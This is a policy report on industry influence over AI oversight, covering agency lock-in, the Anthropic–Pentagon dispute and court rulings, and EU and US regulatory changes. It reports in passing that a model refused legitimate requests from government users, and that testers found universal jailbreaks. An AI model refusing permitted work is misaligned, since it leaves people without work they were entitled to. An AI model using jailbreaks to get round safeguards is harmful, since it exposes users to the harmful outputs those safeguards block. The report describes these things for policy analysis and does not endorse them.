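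Movement from government to companies may be more worrying than the reverse, because an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please it. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), cited by Wei and colleagues, found that US patent examiners approved more patents for firms that later hired them. Researchers can detect a small bias among patent examiners because they make thousands of comparable decisions. An AI institute might assess 30 models a year, which is too few for the same method.

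An assessor can collect each senior official's previous employer, shareholdings and next job, and check which officials stepped aside from decisions about companies they had ties to. Job history alone doesn't prove that an official is biased or impartial. If a former OpenAI employee approves a harsh report on OpenAI, that is evidence against bias.

Company money can also shape the research that officials read. Ten of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry steering academic work or promoting particular researchers, and nine described companies controlling what information reaches the government. These counts reflect experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies do these things. A 2021 study by Abdalla and Abdalla found that, at four leading universities, most computer science professors with known funding had financial ties to large technology companies.

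Such ties do not make a finding wrong, and the money often pays for computing that universities could not afford. A bigger problem may be that some studies are never done, because a professor who needs a company's model for her next project has a reason to avoid questions that would annoy the company. An assessor can look for this by listing the experts who advised on a rule, noting who funded each of them, and comparing the advice of those with company funding to that of equally qualified experts without it.

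IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including the centre's. That would ease the shortage of money, but developers could end up paying for part of the government body that evaluates them.

### Evidence that governments can judge for themselves

Industry expertise can improve oversight. For example, a developer might point out that a planned test would miss a dangerous behaviour. But the regulator needs enough skill to recognise good advice and turn down bad advice. An assessor should look for cases where officials checked a company's technical objection and rejected it.

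Public bodies are also building tests that developers have not seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data the agency keeps private. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, but they can still decide whether to submit it.

The UK institute has gone further and published findings that developers would probably not have publicized themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These methods get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute had no legal right of access, so a well-funded institute can produce independent evidence through voluntary cooperation. But developers could withdraw that cooperation, and an institute that knows this may hold back criticism to keep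 its access. An assessor can look for signs of this in the changes between draft and final reports.

The EU depends less on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. A developer that refuses or supplies false information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

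These powers give the AI Office access to developers' information, but its staff still need the expertise to know which documents to request and to notice what is missing from the reply. The powers are only a few months old. The best evidence of how well they work will be how many requests the office has sent, how long developers took to answer, and whether the office's staff have ever found a mistake in an answer.

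## Checking whether government can replace a company's systems

An agency that can't judge an AI system itself is in less danger if it can easily switch to another. The supplier has power over any agency that can't switch, even one whose experts know what is wrong with the product.

### How a purchase becomes lock-in

Lock-in happens when switching suppliers would take so much time or money that the customer stays. It can begin with a very low price. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 for a year through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Google then offered its Gemini tools for 47 cents per agency until the end of 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. If the price later rose to, for example, $30 per user a month, an agency with 10,000 users would go from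 paying $1 to $3.6 million a year.

The offers alone do not show lock-in. Anthropic's ended early because President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude in February 2026. The first year of OpenAI's offer ended in August 2026, and the Google and xAI offers run longer. For each agency, an assessor should get the first purchase order after the discount period and check whether the agency compared other products before signing. An agency that paid far more without comparing products may be locked in, while one that dropped the tool or bought a rival's was not.

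During the trial, staff write prompts and templates that suit one model, and contractors build software around it. A rival's model may respond differently to the same prompts, so someone has to rewrite and retest them. Mondaq describes contractors who had to remove Claude from proposal drafting, code generation, document review and data analysis.

Security approval can prolong the advantage a company gains from a short technical lead. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it got clearance to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. A developer without clearance could overtake Claude within months and still be unable to replace it on a classified network.

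The agency also loses skill as caseworkers who used to do the job retire or move on and nobody trains new ones. After a few years, the agency can't go back to doing the work by hand, and it may no longer know enough to write a good specification for another supplier.

### Four tests of dependence

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a month and pays one company $10 million a year for AI that handles most of them.

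| Test | Result for the invented agency |
|---|---|
| What share of the work rests on one supplier? | 70,000 claims a month, or 70 per cent |
| How long would a replacement take, and what would it cost? | nine months and $12 million |
| Can the supplier restrict or change the model? | yes, with one month's notice |
| Can the agency test a substitute? | partly, using 1,000 old claims with known correct answers |

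If the supplier withdrew, the number of unprocessed claims would be

backlog = (q − r) × (T − N)

where q is the number of claims the AI handles each month, r the number of those that staff could take on, T the months needed to replace the system, and N the months of notice. If staff could take on 15,000 claims, the backlog would reach 55,000 × 8, or 440,000 claims. That is more than four months of the agency's entire work.

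| Change | Backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 440,000 |
| The agency has kept enough caseworkers to take on 40,000 claims | 240,000 |
| The supplier must give six months' notice | 165,000 |
| The agency has already approved a second supplier, so a switch takes two months | 55,000 |

The supplier's share of the work alone is therefore a poor measure of dependence. If the AI handled 95 per cent of claims but the agency could replace it within the notice period, losing it would not create a backlog.

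Switching costs also let the supplier raise its price. Suppose the agency plans three years ahead and a rival would charge the same $10 million a year. Spread over three years, the $12 million cost of switching is $4 million a year, so the agency saves money by staying as long as the price increase is smaller than that. The supplier could charge up to 40 per cent more before the agency had a financial reason to leave, and more if the agency feared a backlog.

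Withdrawal would cost the supplier $10 million a year in revenue. That would matter to a small software firm that depends on this contract, but hardly at all to a leading AI developer. An assessor should therefore look at how much each side would lose.

The agency's 1,000 old claims are enough for a rough comparison. If two models each decide about 95 per cent of claims correctly and their errors are unrelated, their scores could differ by almost two percentage points by chance. At 70,000 claims a month, a real difference of two points would mean 1,400 more wrong decisions each month. The agency would want several thousand test claims before trusting a substitute, and it should collect them while it still has caseworkers who can tell which answers are right.

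### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026 the US government tried to remove one of its main AI suppliers from all its systems, which tested its dependence unusually directly.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 the Pentagon and the company signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

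That autumn the two sides began negotiating a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The dispute intensified after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

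On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of instead forcing Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

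The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products.

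Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### What the two sides argued

The Pentagon argued that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier that forbids lawful uses is claiming a veto over those decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote that an AI model is a "black box" that the company could alter or disable during an operation. In court, the government instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a later version of the model before delivering it.

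Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another one. The company objected to the government using a law meant for saboteurs to punish it for its public statements and negotiating position.

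The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of control, which an assessor should keep apart:

- **A contract term** bans a use, but the customer may be physically able to go ahead anyway. Anthropic's two restrictions were of this kind, and the company could not see how the military used Claude.
- **Training** can make a model refuse a task whatever the contract allows. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.
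- **Remote access** would let the supplier change the model or switch it off. Anthropic had no such access to models installed on the Pentagon's systems.

The evidence is therefore against Michael's original claim. His later worry about new versions is harder to dismiss, because training can change what a model will do. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, but tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

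### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | yes | no |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic's speech? | yes | no, it acted over a contract term |
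| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | no | yes |
| Outcome | designation unlawful | designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term was nothing like the hidden sabotage that § 3252 covers. She also thought the government's security reasons were a pretext. The risk memo came from Michael, who was running the negotiations with Anthropic, and was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Regulations required the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, not Michael, to provide the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

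Judge Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.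 The majority also held that the president and the defence secretary must weigh the competing risks.

The courts disagreed about supply-chain risk because the two laws are worded differently, but the wording does not explain why one court saw punishment for speech and the other saw a contract dispute. Part of that difference may be because the California case also covered the president's order to every agency.

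Most leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could make almost any of them a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

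Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, saying that it raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

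### How easily the government replaced Claude

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Anthropic's models. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and GSA suspended it on USAi, a shared platform that offers agencies AI models. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Substitutes were also available. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the order, and one Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for its work with the US drug regulator.

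To judge how easily agencies replaced Claude, an assessor would have to compare their output and error rates before and after the switch. The speed of the switch isn't enough evidence, because an agency can turn off a tool in an hour even if it needs that tool. Three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no complete list of what relied on Claude. Any damage also had only four weeks to appear before Judge Lin suspended the orders on 26 March.

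Claude was harder to remove from military systems. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing it ended on 1 September, but on 26 September ETV Bharat still described the removal as continuing. The work may have been difficult, or the lawsuits may have slowed it.

Officials who had been told to give up Claude were quickly interested in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which rivals could not yet match. The company announced it in April, less than six weeks after the president's order. News reports in the California court record said that the National Security Agency and NASA soon began to deploy it. Mythos's technical lead may not be the only reason, since the court had suspended the orders by then and Anthropic was supporting government users at no cost.

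### How much leverage each side had

The Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept them. By Lazar's definition, neither had power over the other on this point.

Competition was the main limit on Anthropic's leverage. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models, or try to force a company to supply one.

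The Pentagon's contract gave it little leverage over Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would have paid $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The government's most powerful threat was the ban on dealings with contractors, for which it later conceded that it had no legal basis. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and the company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

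A government can still do damage before a court stops it, if a court stops it at all. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller supplier might give in at once, which would give the government more leverage whether or not its demand was wise.

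### Why SpaceX was harder to replace

In June 2025 President Trump fell out publicly with Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, and suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services.

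| | Claude in civilian offices | Claude in military systems | SpaceX crew flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | other assistants | other models, after security approval and testing | no other American spacecraft in regular service |
| Time to replace | hours or days to switch off | at least the planned 180 days | probably years |
| What the government did | told agencies to stop | ordered removal | kept the contracts |

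Government can replace an AI developer more easily than SpaceX because an agency can put a new model on computers it already owns or rents, while a new spacecraft needs factories, test flights and safety certification. This difference would shrink if a competitor to SpaceX began flying astronauts regularly, or if an AI developer became the only company cleared for a particular network.

Musk's retreat also shows that a supplier may be reluctant to use its leverage. SpaceX relied on income from government contracts and would have lost a major customer had he not retreated. The reported review is evidence of structural power because it shows that officials felt unable to stop using SpaceX, but it does not show that the company used this power to get a rule changed.

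### When a supplier has power over its customer

A supplier has power over an agency if cutting off service would seriously harm the agency before it could find a replacement, and if the supplier could manage without the agency's business. The hypothetical benefits agency pays only $10 million a year, but it is more vulnerable to its supplier than a department that spends ten times as much on AI assistants it could replace in a week.

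Competition weakens this power only if rivals would offer better terms. An agency with five suppliers can switch if one raises its price, but switching won't help if all five impose the same restriction. It also helps little if all five rent the same underlying model, because a change by its developer would affect them all.

The government's legal powers can offset a supplier's leverage, but they work better for removing a product than for keeping it running. Hegseth could order Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. A benefits agency that loses its AI on a month's notice needs working software and trained staff, and a court order can't provide either in time.

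The most dangerous situation is one in which an AI system handles an essential service, only one supplier is approved, and the agency has no staff who can do the work or test an alternative. Claude did not have that position in most civilian agencies in 2026. A developer could reach it in one benefits office or intelligence unit long before reaching it across the government, so assessors should apply the tests to each function separately.

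## Judging whether industry influence has weakened oversight

A government can depend on a company's systems and still regulate it strictly. To show that industry has weakened oversight, an assessor has to find an actual change and trace it to something companies did. An assessor can test for this in four steps, based on the definition of regulatory capture.

### The test in four steps

1. State what changed in law, enforcement or institutions, with the date and the wording before and after. A speech or a draft bill is not yet a change.
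2. Say whose interest the change served, judged by the goal that lawmakers gave for the rule when they adopted it.
3. Identify the mechanism, meaning who met, paid, hired, sued or persuaded whom before the decision.
4. Ask whether the government would have done the same anyway because of ideology, rivalry with China or cost.

Many accusations of capture skip the fourth step. If the change did happen, the chance that influence made the difference is

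(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

where p₁ is the probability of the change with the industry's influence and p₀ the probability without it. This assumes that the influence never made the change less likely. If lobbying raised the odds from 30 to 90 per cent, there is a 67 per cent chance that the change would not have happened without it.

Nobody can observe p₀, but some evidence can help us estimate it, such as whether officials argued for the change before companies did, or whether governments that companies hardly lobbied made the same choice. An official who favours companies even when doing so contradicts her stated principles is more likely to be acting under influence.

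### What two studies can tell an assessor

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and advocacy, which included dinners and private meetings as well as formal lobbying, in 13. Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured US policy.

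The interviewers asked the experts which mechanisms on a list mattered most, and the list may have prompted some answers. They did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews are also old, and at the time no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

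In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Two researchers read each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, only some of the same for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. They removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

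The choice of articles also made a large difference. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing capture, and the other 75 from a search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, partly because much of it never becomes news.

Birhane and colleagues also count it as capture when a government repeats industry arguments. But a minister who says regulation harms competitiveness may have heard this from a lobbyist or may have long believed it, and a news article seldom shows which. They also count exaggerating what a technology can do, though this may not change any policy.

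The study calls capture an emergency but says it does not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also quotes a statement that the researchers cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The study gives an assessor a good checklist for the third step but cannot replace the other three steps.

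### The record up to December 2026

| Change | Effect on oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU delay of high-risk duties | weaker until late 2027 or 2028 | in force |
| New EU bans and wider enforcement powers | stronger | in force |
| US statute overriding state AI laws | depends on its terms | not passed |
| US executive order against state AI laws | weaker if states give way | in force, but does not itself repeal state laws |
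| Colorado's rewritten AI law | weaker | signed |
| Connecticut's AI law | stronger | signed |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws | weaker if adopted and upheld | proposed in July |
| FTC inquiry into AI developers | stronger if it leads to action | confirmed in September |
| White House accord with six companies | unclear | signed, voluntary |

A law that binds thousands of companies matters more than a voluntary promise by six, so counting the rows would not show whether oversight has become stronger or weaker overall.

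### Working through the EU's delay

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

National Law Review warns companies not to treat the law as a general pause in regulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also bans more uses of AI and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The new bans cover "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Because the law strengthened oversight in these areas, the assessment should focus on the delay.

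**Whose interest did the delay serve?** The AI Act is meant both to promote the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The delay serves the first aim by saving companies money. It seems to work against the second, because someone rejected by faulty hiring software in early 2027 lacks protections that the original timetable would have given her, though those protections might not have worked well in August 2026. The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the necessary standards and support measures had to be in place first. Without technical standards, a careful company may not know how to comply, and an inspector may struggle to prove that a careless one has broken the law.

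The main beneficiaries are companies that build or use AI for these purposes, including banks, recruitment firms and makers of medical devices. Leading AI developers benefit less directly, through customers who can adopt AI with fewer obligations. In August 2026, as planned, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If leading developers had captured the process, they would probably have delayed these rules, which apply to them most directly.

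**How did industry try to influence it?** Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025. These sums cover lobbying on many laws. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that large technology companies had met far-right members of the European Parliament more often before the proposal.

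Industry's access to officials does not by itself explain which rules are adopted. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. The EU still adopted the duties for high-risk AI systems the following year.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl therefore went further and compared lobby papers with the Commission's text. One comparison covered data protection rules, which the Commission proposed to change at the same time. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked the Commission to clarify that coded data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people behind it, and the Commission proposed almost exactly that.

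Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abuse the right of access. The German government had also lobbied for a change to this right. On automated decisions, the two groups conclude that insurers probably had more influence than technology companies. A close match in wording shows that officials may have used a lobby paper, but an assessor must still check who else asked for the same thing and who asked first.

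**Would the EU have proposed the delay anyway?** The Reuters article *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) described the proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. Only the second aim directly concerns those companies, but the other two overlap with what they had asked for.

The missing standards are the best evidence that some delay was likely even without lobbying. Suppose an assessor thinks the missing standards made a delay 70 per cent likely and lobbying raised this to 90 per cent. The chance that lobbying made the difference is then about 22 per cent (20 divided by 90). This estimate would be too low if companies had helped to make the standards late. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down standards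 bodies. To check this, an assessor would need the standards committees' minutes, with the dates of drafts and objections and the name of whoever raised each objection.

The length of the delay needs its own explanation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law fixes the start at those latest dates. This helps companies plan, but the public must wait even if the standards are ready early. An assessor should find out who asked for fixed dates.

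The European Parliament (2026) adopted the law on 16 June, seven months after the proposal. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, six days before the original duties would have begun. Lawmakers had a deadline to meet, so the EU's speed is not evidence of improper pressure.

The technology lobby did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association, called the outcome disappointing and complained of "minimal improvements" to the AI Act. Lobbyists who want further concessions have a reason to sound dissatisfied, but most of the Act did survive, which is consistent with the complaint.

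Industry therefore probably influenced the delay, but capture is unproven. The case for capture would be much stronger if internal documents showed that officials expected the standards to be ready in time and chose the longer delay because companies wanted it. The recitals, listed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, set out lawmakers' reasons and are a starting point. But lawmakers write recitals to justify a decision, so emails and earlier drafts are better evidence of why they made it.

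### Preemption in the United States

Industry supporters want one national standard for AI instead of different rules in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, whose members are technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own forecast of how much state laws slow adoption.

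Congress has moved away from what the industry wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train very large models. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

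In November Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a state could keep a 15-day deadline but not a 60-day one. It is less clear whether a state could keep a law that requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, despite the AI industry's spending on the midterms.

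The Trump administration has tried to reach the same goal without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC invited comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the policy, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this.

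A state may still back down from a law before a court rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The law did change, and xAI's lawsuit is a specific way the company could have influenced it. But Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original law, so he may have wanted a weaker one whatever xAI did. Legislators may also have been responding to the Justice Department's suit rather than xAI's. An assessor should check whether the replacement was first drafted before or after each lawsuit was filed, and ask legislators whether they feared losing in court.

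A failed AI bill in Utah shows how hard it is to separate industry influence from ideology. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate.

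The letter is good evidence that the federal government intervened, but it does not show that a company asked it to. The administration generally opposes state AI rules and often says that America must lead in AI. An official who fears losing a race with China could have written the letter without hearing from a lobbyist. But experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly cite the race with China to argue against regulation, so the official's belief might come partly from industry. It would help to know whether she held that view before she dealt with AI companies, and who saw the letter before she sent it.

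Industry has also lost in the states. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law. That low share is weak evidence of lobbying's influence, because most bills fail for ordinary reasons. Better evidence would be a bill that had the votes to pass until companies opposed it.

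Supporters of a national standard can argue for it without arguing for weak rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that conflicting state requirements would be especially expensive for small businesses. Some states, for instance, require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they may keep to do so. Alan Butler of EPIC agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted it to match the strongest state protections. A company that wants only consistency should be willing to accept such a law.

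### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but no court can enforce these promises.

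The accord weakens oversight only if it replaces something stronger. No federal law then required such audits, so a company that keeps its promise will face more scrutiny than before. But lawmakers may treat the accord as a reason not to pass a binding law. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that voluntary commitments set the agenda for regulation in this way. An assessor can check whether any lawmakers cited the accord when they withdrew support for a bill. The incoming Democratic majorities have promised to investigate AI companies, which suggests that the accord has not satisfied them.

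The next day an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can order companies to produce documents, which could give the government some of the information that developers have and it lacks. But an agency can open an inquiry and later drop it, so the useful evidence will be what the FTC demands and publishes, and whether it penalises anyone.

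The same agency has proposed limiting state AI laws while investigating AI companies. A fully captured agency would be unlikely to investigate those companies. An administration that wants the federal government, rather than the states, to control AI might do both. The administration's attempt to exclude Anthropic from government work also shows that it doesn't simply do what leading developers want.

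### Weak rules or strict rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture can produce weak rules, or strict rules that only leading companies can afford to follow. Companies' calls for regulation help test for both, since a company that wants only weak rules has no obvious reason to ask for regulation.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic has helped fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. Experts gave Wei and colleagues several explanations for such behaviour. Some companies may sincerely care about safety. Others may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. A company may also want to embarrass a badly behaved rival.

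A strict rule could protect a leading developer if complying costs smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. If a rule cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, which in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. A rival with annual revenue of $600 million would pay more than 8 per cent.

Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies. Utah's bill put its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, so those duties would have applied to a rival with $600 million but not to a start-up with $100 million. Such an exemption protects the smallest companies but may leave a barrier for those just large enough to challenge the leaders.

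Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI rules against competitors. One expert doubted that developers were doing this, reasoning that they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. Given Anthropic's revenue, that reason no longer holds. Another expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. This objection is still strong for rivals that train their own leading models, but weaker for companies that adapt cheap open-weight models.

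Small developers have their own reasons to call strict rules a conspiracy by large ones. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined Mistral, a challenger to the leading American developers. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from parts of the AI Act.

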